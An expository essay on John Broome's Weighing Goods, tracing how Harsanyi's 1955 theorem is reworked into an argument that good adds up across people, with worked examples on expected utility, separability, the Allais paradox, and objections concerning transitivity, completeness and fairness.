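# John Broome's Weighing Goods (1991): adding up good across people, states of nature and times

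## From Harsanyi's theorem to a theory of good, 1955 to 1990

*Weighing Goods* (1991), by the British economist and philosopher John Broome, is about how the good of different people, in different possible outcomes and at different times, combines into overall good. Public decisions constantly raise this question. A new road helps commuters but harms the people who live beside it, may or may not relieve traffic, and costs money now for benefits that arrive over decades. Judging whether it would be better to build the road requires combining all these considerations. Broome argues that, if the population is the same whatever one chooses, overall good is the sum of people's good. He reaches this conclusion by reworking a theorem that another economist, John Harsanyi, published in 1955.

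Broome came to ethics from economics. In Bradley and Fleurbaey's interview *John Broome* (2021), he describes starting out in general equilibrium theory and optimal taxation. The book began as a long paper he wrote in 1982–83 while visiting All Souls College, Oxford. He followed it with articles on fairness in the bearing of risk, on whether social preferences should be consistent, and on Harsanyi's theorem. He brought the parts together in seminars at Princeton in 1988 and finished writing during a term's leave from Bristol University in 1989. The book contains a good deal of mathematics, but nothing beyond elementary algebra.

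### Prospects and utility

Economists often lay out a choice under uncertainty as a table. Each column is a state of nature, one of the ways the world might turn out as far as the chooser knows. Each row is a prospect, an option described by its outcome in each state. If the states are rain and sunshine, taking an umbrella to work is the prospect of staying dry in both, and leaving it at home is the prospect of getting wet if it rains and staying dry if it's sunny.

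Expected utility theory starts from a ranking of such prospects and imposes some axioms on it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four. The ranking must compare every pair of prospects (completeness), and it must not run in circles (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others must not change which of them is better (independence). And if one prospect is better than a second, which is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst must fall just below the middle one and another just above it (continuity). Broome calls a ranking that satisfies axioms of this kind coherent. For any coherent ranking there are numbers, utilities, that one can attach to outcomes so that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility:

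U(A) = p(S₁)U(A₁) + p(S₂)U(A₂) + …

Here p(S₁) is the probability of the first state and A₁ is the outcome that prospect A gives in it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to illustrate how utilities are assigned. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries second and coconuts least. The coconut gets utility 0 and the banana gets 1. To find the strawberry's utility, we consider gambles that yield either a banana or a coconut. If the person is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of a banana, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If they are indifferent when the chance of a banana is only 10%, it has utility 0.1.

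The endpoints were arbitrary. If we put the coconut at 20 and the banana at 40, the strawberry moves from 0.5 to 30, and the ranking of prospects stays the same. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes what they represent. As Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, it preserves the ratios between differences in utility, so if one difference is twice as big as another on one scale, it is twice as big on all of them. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, a utility of zero does not mean that an outcome is worthless, and nothing so far lets us compare one unit of Ann's utility with one unit of Bob's.

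Economists also use "utility" for how well off a person is. In the abstract of his 1991 article on the word, which he reprints in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, Broome calls this ambiguity very damaging and reserves the term for the number that represents a ranking. He uses "good" or "well-being" for how well things go for a person.

### Three dimensions, and what it takes to add along them

Expected utility is a sum across states of nature. Utilitarians add good across people, and one might also add it across the times of a person's life. *Weighing Goods* treats people, states and times as three dimensions in which good is located. A benefit comes to somebody, at some time, in some state. Whether adding along a dimension makes sense depends on separability. A ranking is separable when the way it orders alternatives that differ only in some locations does not depend on what happens in the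 others.

Four distributions of well-being among three people make the idea concrete. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Distribution | Ann | Bob | Cath | Total | Sum of products in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| X | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 39 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 41 |

W and X differ only in what Ann and Bob get. Ann and Bob get the same in Y as in W, and the same in Z as in X, but Cath is better off in Y and Z. Ann and Bob are separable from Cath if W is better than X exactly when Y is better than Z, and if the same holds for any other numbers that fit this pattern. Ranking by the total passes this test, since X is one unit higher than W and Z is one unit higher than Y. The last column uses a rule from *Lessons from economics* that fails the test. The rule multiplies people's well-being together in pairs and adds up the products.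 It ranks W above X but Z above Y, so which distribution between Ann and Bob is better depends on whether Cath has 1 or 5.

The rule counts every gain to anybody as an improvement, treats people alike, and favours an equal division of a given total, but no one can rewrite it as a sum with one term per person. Broome cites the economist Gérard Debreu's result that, if numbers can represent a ranking, some representation is a sum exactly when every group of locations is separable. The definition of separability stays the same if the columns stand for three states of nature or three years of one life instead of people. The axioms of expected utility already guarantee separability across states, but separability across people needs an argument, which Harsanyi's theorem supplies.

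### Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

In the first decades of the twentieth century, economists began to talk about preferences instead of pleasure and pain, partly because they held that preferences could be observed. This made it hard to remain a utilitarian, because preferences seemed to give no way of comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and utilitarians need such comparisons to add up good across people. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome says that large areas of welfare economics were left with the Pareto principle, by which one state of affairs is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. He calls it "a very weak and fairly useless moral theory", since few real choices meet its condition.

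John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory an axiomatic basis in 1944, and utility numbers with meaningful differences returned to economics. According to Weymark's encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C.* (2013), there was near consensus over the next decade that these numbers were useful for analysing individual choice but irrelevant to social welfare. Harsanyi disagreed, and published his theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He had fled Hungary in 1950 and taken up a lectureship in Queensland a few years later. In 1994 he shared the Nobel Prize for work on game theory.

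The theorem is about preferences. Suppose that each person has coherent preferences among prospects, and that there are social preferences among the same prospects, also coherent. Suppose too that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody is. Then the social ranking goes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. In a footnote Harsanyi suggested a stronger link between individuals and society, and Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, builds it in from the start: if somebody prefers one prospect and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too. With that addition every weight is positive, and one can choose utility scales for the h members of society so that

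U_g(A) = U₁(A) + U₂(A) + … + U_h(A)

for every prospect A, where U_g is social utility.

The weights have disappeared only because the units of utility can be chosen freely. If society gives Bob's utility a weight of three, one can triple every number on his scale and drop the weight, and the new scale represents his preferences as well as the old one did. So the formula does not show that people count equally. In the formula, the choice of units determines how much each person's gains count, and the theorem leaves that choice open.

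Even so, the result is surprising. The premises don't explicitly include addition, which enters through the arithmetic of probability. They also don't look especially utilitarian. Harsanyi defended the link between individual and social preferences as a kind of individualism that gives no weight to the interests of a "superindividual state". A liberal who had never thought of adding up people's welfare could accept that.

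Whether the utilities in the sum measure well-being is a separate question. In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes at length, Kenneth Arrow pointed out that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale with its square, and then describe the person as maximising the expected value of the square root. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 5. The person prefers the middle one for sure to an even gamble between the other two, because 3 is more than 2.5. On the squared scale the outcomes have values 0, 9 and 25, and a person who maximises the expected square root makes the same choice. But the step from the bottom outcome to the middle one, which is larger than the step from middle to top on the original scale, is smaller on the squared scale. So we cannot tell from the person's choices which scale measures how much better off she becomes. Arrow wrote that using the original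 scale to measure welfare would leave the distribution of income to be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". Harsanyi disagreed and took utility to express how much a person's goals matter to her. Whether there is a better case for reading utility as well-being became the main dispute after 1991.

### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

Broome had a different worry, about the premises. Harsanyi's own proof takes probabilities to be objective and known to everybody. Later proofs let people hold their own beliefs, but Broome points out that these proofs also require those beliefs to agree. On the way to deriving the sum, they establish that if individual and social preferences are all coherent, and society follows every unanimous preference, then everybody must assign the same probability to every event. Broome calls this the Probability Agreement Theorem. Since real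 people assign different probabilities, the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem generally contradict each other.

An invented example shows how. Ann thinks rain tomorrow is 80% likely, and Bob thinks it is 20% likely. They consider a bet that Ann wins if it rains and Bob wins if it stays dry. The winner gains 1 unit of well-being and the loser loses 1.5, perhaps because losing is itself unpleasant.

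| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | −1.5 |
| Bob | −1.5 | +1 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

By her own probabilities, Ann expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. Bob, whose probabilities for the weather are reversed, also expects to gain 0.5. Both want to bet, so by the Pareto principle betting is better. But betting lowers the total by 0.5 whether or not it rains. A coherent overall ranking that gives Ann and Bob equal weight must therefore rank betting below not betting, whatever probability it assigns to rain.

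The Probability Agreement Theorem implies that no choice of weights and probabilities can rescue the principle for all prospects. Giving Ann's well-being double weight and setting the chance of rain at 90% does put this bet ahead, by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, but the conflict returns for other prospects.

Ann and Bob's agreement seems to carry no authority, since they agree about the bet only because they disagree about the weather. Mongin (2016) later called such cases "spurious unanimity" and argued that unanimous preferences have no normative standing unless the reasons behind them are also unanimous.

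Economists had one way to avoid this problem, the "ex post" approach, which Broome had argued for in 1982. On this approach, social preferences respect what people want among final outcomes and ignore their preferences among uncertain prospects, which mix wants with beliefs. Ann and Bob would then have no joint verdict on the bet for society to follow. By 1990 Broome saw a powerful objection, that there may be no final outcomes of the required kind. Savage, whose version of expected utility theory most economists used, had given a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. But a swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how anyone values the swim depends on beliefs about probabilities. Broome did not regard the objection as conclusive, since complete possible worlds might still serve as outcomes. He nevertheless tested Harsanyi's theorem in a theory due to Ethan Bolker and Richard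 Jeffrey, in which every prospect breaks down into further prospects, so there are no final outcomes for the ex post approach to use. The theorem holds there too, but only under very stringent assumptions.

### From preference to good

Broome's own solution was to keep the theorem's algebra but apply it to betterness instead of preferences. He made this change in *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (1987), an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and kept it in the book, where chapter 7 explains why the argument cannot rest on preferences. He replaces each person's preferences with her betterness relation, the ranking of prospects by which is better for her, and social preferences with general betterness, the ranking by which is better overall. He also replaces the Pareto principle with the principle of personal good: prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall,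 and a prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall.

Whether the bet is good for Ann no longer depends on her forecast. Let p be the probability of rain that bears on how good the bet is, the same for both of them, and suppose that a prospect's value for a person is her expected well-being. The bet is worth 2.5p − 1.5 to Ann and 1 − 2.5p to Bob. It is good for Ann only if p is above 0.6 and good for Bob only if p is below 0.4, so it can never be good for both, and the conflict with the overall ranking disappears. But anyone who speaks of the goodness of a prospect must now explain which probabilities count, if not those that Ann and Bob happen to hold. This is a real difficulty, though it seems worth accepting, since a person can plainly be wrong about whether a bet is good for her.

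In *Weighing Goods* Broome calls the Pareto principle, which he gave up, "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it ties individual preferences to general good. He allows two purer links. One is the democratic view that people's preferences should decide what comes about. The other is the view that the good of individuals determines general good. Ann and Bob's wish to bet may be an excellent reason to let them, without being evidence that the bet makes the world better.

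Broome later gave the name preferencism to the view that a person's good is whatever she prefers, at least when she is well informed. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, a chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), he remarked that Harsanyi, as an economist, had naturally put his arguments in preferencist terms. Yet Harsanyi did not stick to this view. To compare his own utility from a new car with a friend's from a new sailboat, he proposed to ask what he would get from the sailboat if he had his friend's hobby and skill. This estimates a benefit before there is any preference to consult. Broome's chapter ends by rejecting preference-based utilitarianism because preferences cannot supply the comparisons between people that adding up their good requires. Harsanyi had hoped that everyone would turn out to have the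 same preferences between living one person's life and living another's. Broome saw no reason to expect this. He would rather be a philosopher than an economist, and he supposed that many economists felt the reverse.

Broome acknowledges in the book's preface that many economists will suspect paternalism here. If Ann's good can differ from what she prefers, someone else may claim to know it better than she does. Broome answers that talk of good is more general, because it covers both the cases in which a person's preferences determine her good and the cases, which he is sure exist, in which they do not. "It is not paternalistic simply to speak of a person's good," he writes. This is right as far as it goes, since one can think the bet bad for Ann and still think that nobody should stop her. But an official who chose policies by general good alone would sometimes overrule what everyone affected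 wanted. Defending or forbidding that requires a view about what governments may do, which a ranking of prospects by their goodness does not contain.

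## The argument of 1991: why good adds up across people

The first chapter of *Weighing Goods* is titled "The Structure of Good", and the argument that follows is about which prospects are better than others, not directly about what anyone should do. To draw conclusions about what we should do, we need a teleological theory of ethics, on which the rightness of an act depends on how good it is compared with the alternatives. Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, a comment on Broome's later book *Weighing Lives* (2004), points out that this requirement rules out little. The goodness of an act need not lie in its consequences, and someone who cares about rights can count the violation of a right among the things that make an act worse.

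Teleology rules out the view that an act can be best and still forbidden. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome describes police holding a man they know to be innocent. The public believes him guilty of a terrible crime, and many people will die in riots if he goes unpunished. One could agree that punishing him would bring about the most good and still deny that the police may do it. The addition theorem does not bear on that disagreement, because its premises and conclusion concern only how prospects rank. According to Vallentyne, Broome explicitly declined to endorse teleology in *Weighing Lives*, insisting only that an act's goodness sometimes counts in favour of its being permissible and never against.

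### What counts as a different outcome

The theorem requires both personal and general betterness to be coherent, and Broome argues that they are. In chapter 5, he defends the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements on rational preferences. In chapter 6, he extends the axioms to good by arguing that a rational person could prefer prospects exactly in the order of their goodness, so that order must have the structure of rational preferences.

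The most contested axiom is the sure-thing principle, which is separability across states of nature. Under this principle, an outcome that two prospects share in some state makes no difference to their ranking. The best-known counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais, uses a lottery with a hundred tickets and prizes in millions.

| Prospect | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
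|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because D's prize is much bigger and the chance of winning is nearly the same. But A and B have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover the last column, A looks just like C and B looks just like D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

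A defender of these people can reply that the table leaves out disappointment. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and will feel terrible about it, whereas someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 was probably going to win nothing anyway. So the two zeros in the first column are different outcomes, and once the table includes the disappointment, the preferences no longer violate the principle.

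But this kind of defence can excuse anything. Broome makes the point with a traveller called Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But between home and mountaineering he picks mountaineering, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out how Maurice can deny this. He can say that staying home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying home when he could have gone mountaineering. He can then rank his options without a circle, from best to worst, as home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

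Broome objects that anyone with circular preferences could say the same. If every difference in context makes a new outcome, no one can ever violate transitivity, so the axiom is empty.

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a nearly equivalent alternative, in which we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference. On either version, Maurice's defence succeeds only if fear of looking cowardly is a good enough reason to prefer one way of staying home to the other. This gives the axioms content again, but we can't tell by logic alone whether somebody has broken them, because we also need a view about what it is rational to care about.

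Followers of David Hume find this hard to accept. A moderate Humean thinks that any preference is rational as long as it's consistent with the person's other preferences. Broome argues that this position fails because both of his remedies count some preferences as irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't allow, and without a remedy any preferences would count as consistent.

James Dreier tried to defend the Humean with a test. We ask Maurice whether he would rather stay home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. He could never face that choice, but if he has that preference, he does care about the context and his choices are rational. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing and she loves Rome, but going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she would prefer any way of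 staying home to the mountains, so she may fail Dreier's test, yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures what matters to the chooser, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. Gustafsson adopts a similar convention in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

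That may well be the better account of preferences. But *Weighing Goods* ultimately applies the axioms to goodness, where something like Broome's rule is hard to avoid. Whether one outcome is better than another can't depend simply on whether Maurice cares about the difference. Any ranking by goodness already assumes that some differences matter and others don't. Under this rule, the axioms can't settle disputes about what matters. Someone who thinks that disappointment makes an outcome worse has to include it in the outcome before applying the axioms.

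### The theorem

The interpersonal addition theorem concerns a fixed group of people. If each person's betterness relation and the general betterness relation are coherent over the same prospects, and the principle of personal good holds, then we can choose a utility function for each person so that its expected value represents what is better for her and the expected value of the functions' sum represents general betterness. As in Harsanyi's original, the theorem adds up utilities, and interpreting these as amounts of well-being requires a further premise, Bernoulli's hypothesis.

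An example with two people and one coin shows why it is true. The first number in each pair is for Ann and the second is for Bob.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (4, 0) | (0, 6) |

In both prospects Ann has an even chance of 4 and an even chance of 0. Bob has an even chance of 6 and an even chance of 0. So P and Q are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and by the principle of personal good they are equally good overall. Since general betterness is coherent, it has a utility function U, and the expected utilities of P and Q must be equal:

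½U(4, 6) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(4, 0) + ½U(0, 6)

Doubling both sides gives

U(4, 6) + U(0, 0) = U(4, 0) + U(0, 6)

The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set U(0, 0) = 0. Then U(4, 6) = U(4, 0) + U(0, 6). The value of the outcome in which both do well is the sum of one term that depends only on Ann and another that depends only on Bob. The same holds for any other pair, because 4 and 6 are only labels for how Ann and Bob fare.

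These terms are Ann's and Bob's own utilities. Among prospects in which Bob gets 0 whatever happens, the principle of personal good makes the overall ranking the same as Ann's. The expected value of U represents the overall ranking, so within this group it also represents Ann's ranking. This makes U(a, 0) a utility function for Ann. The same reasoning applies to Bob when Ann gets 0 whatever happens.

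Now suppose someone judges outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. The left side of the equation becomes 4 + 0 and the right side becomes 0 + 0. By this rule P is better than Q, even though it isn't better for anybody. Applying the rule to people's expectations instead removes this conflict with personal good, since Ann expects 2 and Bob expects 3 in both prospects, which gives both prospects a value of 2. But then Q has a value of 2 while each of its outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 6), has a value of 0. This violates independence, since swapping one outcome for an equally good one shouldn't change the value of a gamble. Anyone who wants to keep the rule has to give up one of the premises.

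Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same comparison of prospects to show where the weights on people's utilities come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the scale of overall value, a coconut for each of them scores 0 and a banana for each scores 1. Let w be the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v the value of the reverse. If an apple has utility a on Ann's scale, giving her an apple and Bob a coconut has value aw. If a strawberry has utility s on Bob's scale, giving him a strawberry and Ann a coconut has value sv. The coin argument then implies that giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry has value aw + sv.

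For example, let a be 0.6, s be 0.5, w be 0.7 and v be 0.3. The total is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57. The weights have to add up to 1, because two bananas are worth 1, but we can't derive the split of 0.7 and 0.3 from Ann's or Bob's own ranking of fruit. The split is a judgement about how much good a banana does Ann compared with how much it does Bob.

### Broome's proof and the supply of prospects

Broome's own proof, in chapter 10, is less direct. It treats each combination of a person and a state as a separate location of good. With two people and one coin toss, there are four locations: Ann if heads, Ann if tails, Bob if heads and Bob if tails. They form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state. The coherence of general betterness makes each column separable. The principle of personal good makes each row separable, because if two prospects differ only in what Ann gets, the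 one that is better for Ann is better overall.

The economist W. M. Gorman proved that if two separable groups of locations overlap and neither contains the other, then their overlap and their union are separable, and so are the parts outside the overlap, both individually and together. Ann's row and the heads column overlap at a single cell, so that cell is separable. We can apply the theorem repeatedly to find that every group of cells is separable, including the two diagonals. Overall value is then a sum with one term for each cell. Adding the terms in Ann's row gives her utility, and adding the rows gives general utility.

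The last step, from separability to a sum, does not need probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof similar to the one in Broome's appendix to chapter 4. They imagine three people, Ann, Bob and Cat, who start with nothing and like apples, bananas and coconuts respectively. They use a small piece of apple for Ann as the unit of measurement. They find the amount of banana for Bob that would do as much good as that piece of apple, then the further amount that would do as much good again, and so on, marking his bananas at each step. The marks will probably get further apart, since extra fruit does less good for someone who already has plenty. They mark Cat's coconuts in the same way, and use Bob's first step to mark the rest of Ann's apples.

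Because of separability, the marks stay where they are when a third person's holdings change. So taking one step from Bob and giving one to Cat never changes how good things are overall. By repeating such swaps, we can turn any distribution into an equally good one in which a single person holds all the steps. The better of two distributions is therefore the one with more steps in total.

Both the coin argument and the grid need many prospects. Broome's rectangular field assumption supplies them by treating every way of filling in the grid as a prospect. If Ann can get 4 in some state and Bob can get 6, there must also be prospects in which Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 0. Without the assumption, Q might not exist, and the derivation could not start. Harsanyi relied on something similar but stated it only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, because ethics can deal with merely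 possible situations. They add that other proofs of Harsanyi's original version don't need it, but that the algebra in those proofs is less intuitive and the weights are no longer unique.

The proof's assumption about which prospects are available is less harmless when combined with Broome's rule about outcomes. If one outcome is "winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed million", it can't occur in a prospect where nobody gave up a guaranteed million. That combination makes no sense, so it can't be included even as an imaginary prospect. Including this context in the outcome protects the sure-thing principle from Allais's example, but it also rules out some of the prospects that the proof uses.

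Most versions of expected utility theory require us to rank artificial combinations, such as a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Bolker and Jeffrey's theory, which Broome had explored in 1990, avoids some of these because it combines prospects only with the probabilities they actually have. The addition theorem still needs stringent assumptions in this theory.

### Equal weights and comparisons between people

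So far Ann might still count for more than Bob. Impartiality changes this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Ann at 4 and Bob at 6 is then exactly as good as Ann at 6 and Bob at 4. Applying the theorem to both outcomes and rearranging, we get

U_Ann(6) − U_Ann(4) = U_Bob(6) − U_Bob(4)

Raising Bob from level 4 to level 6 adds as much to general utility as raising Ann from level 4 to level 6. The same is true of every pair of levels, so their utility functions differ at most by a constant. Since the constant doesn't affect any comparison, the same function can be used for everybody.

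This step assumes that we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off. In 1987 Broome argued that the theorem itself assumes that people's good can be compared. Richard Jeffrey had held that these comparisons follow from the theorem once we have a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Harsanyi thought that the theorem neither needs nor produces them. He compared this to the way a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has too little information to support any.

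Nebel sides with Harsanyi in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). He proposes treating the weights as constants with units rather than as pure numbers. No one can add three kilograms of apples to two metres of cloth. But if apples cost £2 a kilogram and cloth costs £5 a metre, the bill is £6 + £10 = £16, and nobody has compared a kilogram with a metre. Similarly, Ann's weight could convert units of her good into units of general good, and Bob's could do the same for his. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find that their own derivation supports this reading, since w and v are values on the overall scale from the start. The reading seems right for the bare theorem, but the principle of impartiality has no meaning unless we can compare levels of well-being.

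In *Weighing Goods*, Broome assumes that people's good can be compared, and he also thinks the theorem helps to explain what these comparisons mean. In an online comment, Nebel quotes a passage in which Broome says that when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also determining which benefit is greater. "Ethical judgements help to determine our metric of good," Broome writes. Nebel disagrees and prefers to think there is some independent way to compare people's well-being.

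Suppose we decide that curing Ann's migraine would be better than giving Bob a holiday. On Broome's view, this decision helps to make the cure the larger benefit. That explains how he can add up people's good without weights, but it makes equal weighting partly a matter of definition. Someone who thinks that the holiday would benefit Bob more, but that we should help Ann because she is worse off, would find it hard even to state that view.

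### Objections to the axioms

Vallentyne accepts impartiality and the principle of personal good for a fixed population, but he disputes coherence. If the coherence axioms fail for general betterness, he says, so does Broome's argument for utilitarianism. He first set out his objections in *The Connection Between Prudential and Moral Goodness* (1993) and restated them when he discussed *Weighing Lives*.

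His objection that the sure-thing principle rules out risk aversion is too strong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that expected utility theory allows aversion to risks to well-being, provided that utility rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. Suppose that well-being of 0, 5 and 10 has utility 0, 7 and 10. Then 5 for sure is better than an even chance of 0 or 10, because its utility is 7 and the gamble's expected utility is 5. The principle does exclude caring about risk in the way that Allais's subjects seem to, where the value of a result depends on what would have happened with another ticket. Broome's reply to these subjects depends on whether disappointment, or something like it, is part of the outcome.

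Vallentyne finds continuity problematic because it doesn't let one consideration take absolute priority over another. His example is someone who ranks outcomes first by whether they make some people better off and nobody worse off, and considers equality only to break ties. A more familiar example is the idea that no amount of convenience could outweigh a death. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of the worst outcome be worth taking for a modest gain. People who cross a busy road to buy a newspaper seem to agree, although this doesn't show that every value works the same way.

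The objection to completeness is harder to answer. Vallentyne thinks that some acts may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. For the same reason, he accepts only part of transitivity. He accepts that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then z can't be at least as good as x, but he sees no reason why x and z must be comparable. In a later paper, *Incommensurateness is vagueness* (2021), Broome argues that such cases arise because "better than" is vague, like "redder than", though he calls two of his arguments for this inconclusive. Even if he is right, the theorem requires a complete ranking, and a vague one isn't complete, although one could apply the theorem to each way of making the ranking precise.

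The additive conclusion may also not require all of Broome's assumptions. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove an aggregation theorem for a fixed population that does not depend on the expected utility axioms. They start with a single ranking that contains all comparisons of well-being, within one life and between people. Someone who rejects completeness could therefore keep much of the utilitarian content of Broome's result, but would have to accept comparisons between people from the start.

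Larry Temkin, who reviewed *Weighing Goods* in 1994, has since become known for questioning transitivity. His examples often run along a spectrum, such as one that starts with a terrible pain lasting a year. Making the pain slightly milder but ten times as long seems to make things worse. If we repeat this step often enough, we reach a faint headache that lasts for an immense time. By transitivity, the headache would be worse than the year of terrible pain, which many people find impossible to believe.

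In response to one such example, Broome suggests giving up the belief that no amount of the milder thing could outweigh the other. Qizilbash, in *Transitivity and vagueness* (2005), argues that we can keep both that belief and transitivity. According to a review of Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that we must give up something that now seems obvious, whether it is transitivity, the thought that quality sometimes trumps quantity, or another deeply held principle. Broome defends transitivity by arguing that it is true because of what "better than" means, which Temkin denies.

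Giving up transitivity would cause serious problems. Voorhoeve, in a critical notice of Temkin's work, considers three options, each better than the next, with the last better than the first. Whichever one we choose, we could have chosen something better. Nor can numbers represent such a ranking, because the first option's number would have to be greater than itself.

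## Equality, priority and the measure of well-being: the dispute since 1991

The total amount of good doesn't depend on how it is distributed among people, so those who care about equality can object to adding up good. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome uses this objection to test the principle of personal good. Two people, Ann and Bob, face a coin toss. In each pair of numbers, the first is Ann's well-being and the second is Bob's.

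| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| H | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| J | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

In both G and H, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 2 or 1. The principle of personal good therefore implies that G and H are equally good. But G always leaves Ann and Bob equal and H never does, so an egalitarian will think G is better.

Comparing J with H gives an older example, which the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 1, and a single dose of medicine would raise one of them to 2. Ann gets the dose under J, while a coin toss decides who gets it under H. H seems better because Bob gets a chance. But if people count equally, (2, 1) is as good as (1, 2), so H and J have equally good outcomes whichever way the coin lands. The axioms of expected utility theory then imply that H and J are equally good. Diamond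 concluded that overall betterness does not satisfy those axioms.

Many egalitarians would rank G first, H second and J last, but it's hard to find a simple formula that gives this ranking. If we multiply the two people's levels together and take the expected value, we account only for equality of outcomes, so G scores 2.5 but H and J tie at 2. If we compare the lower of the two people's expectations, we account only for equality of chances, so H beats J by 1.5 to 1 but ties with G. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, still list the tension between these two kinds of equality among the serious drawbacks of Harsanyi's result.

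### Unfairness as a harm

Broome's solution is that inequality is bad when it is unfair, and that unfairness is bad for the person who suffers it. If so, the numbers in the table are wrong, because they omit this harm.

Broome's theory of fairness starts from claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person, and not all reasons are of this kind. Ann's need for the medicine may give her a claim to it. If she is also a surgeon who would save other people, that is another reason to treat her, but it doesn't give her a stronger claim than Bob. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get the same amount. Since only proportions matter, pouring the medicine away would be perfectly fair, though wasteful. If we use it, we can't satisfy both claims, but a lottery can give Ann and Bob equal chances,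 which he regards as a partial substitute for satisfying their claims equally.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how this helps. Suppose that ending up with less than the other, despite an equal claim, lowers Ann's or Bob's good by 0.2. Each of them then expects (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4 from H and 1.5 from G, so G is better for both. In J, Bob doesn't even get a chance, so suppose the unfairness lowers his good by 0.5. The expected totals are 3 for G, 2.8 for H and 2.5 for J, so adding up people's good gives the egalitarian's ranking.

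If tossing a coin is better than simply giving Ann the medicine, it might seem that after Ann wins we should toss again, to restore the equality of chances. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, names Broome among those who raised this objection to valuing equal chances, and reports Epstein and Segal's answer that decisions can depend on the past, so one toss is enough. Counting unfairness as a harm also makes a second toss unnecessary, because losing a fair lottery is a different outcome for Bob from never having had a chance.

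One might suspect that this defence can accommodate any counterexample, because whenever the sum seems to give the wrong answer, we could add further harms until it gives the right one. Broome's rule that outcomes differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other does little to prevent this, since it is plainly rational to care about unfairness.

But the solution also requires unfairness to be bad for the person who suffers it, and that could be false. Suppose Bob never learns that the medicine existed. A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists only in the quality of a person's experience, must say that the unfairness did him no harm. Some inequalities may also be bad without being unfair. Imagine two villages that have never heard of each other, one of which has had much better luck with the weather. If neither has a claim on anyone, the difference is not unfair on Broome's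 theory. Anyone who still thinks the difference is bad has a counterexample that his solution does not answer. So the theorem is falsifiable, but its defence depends on a contestable view of what is good for people.

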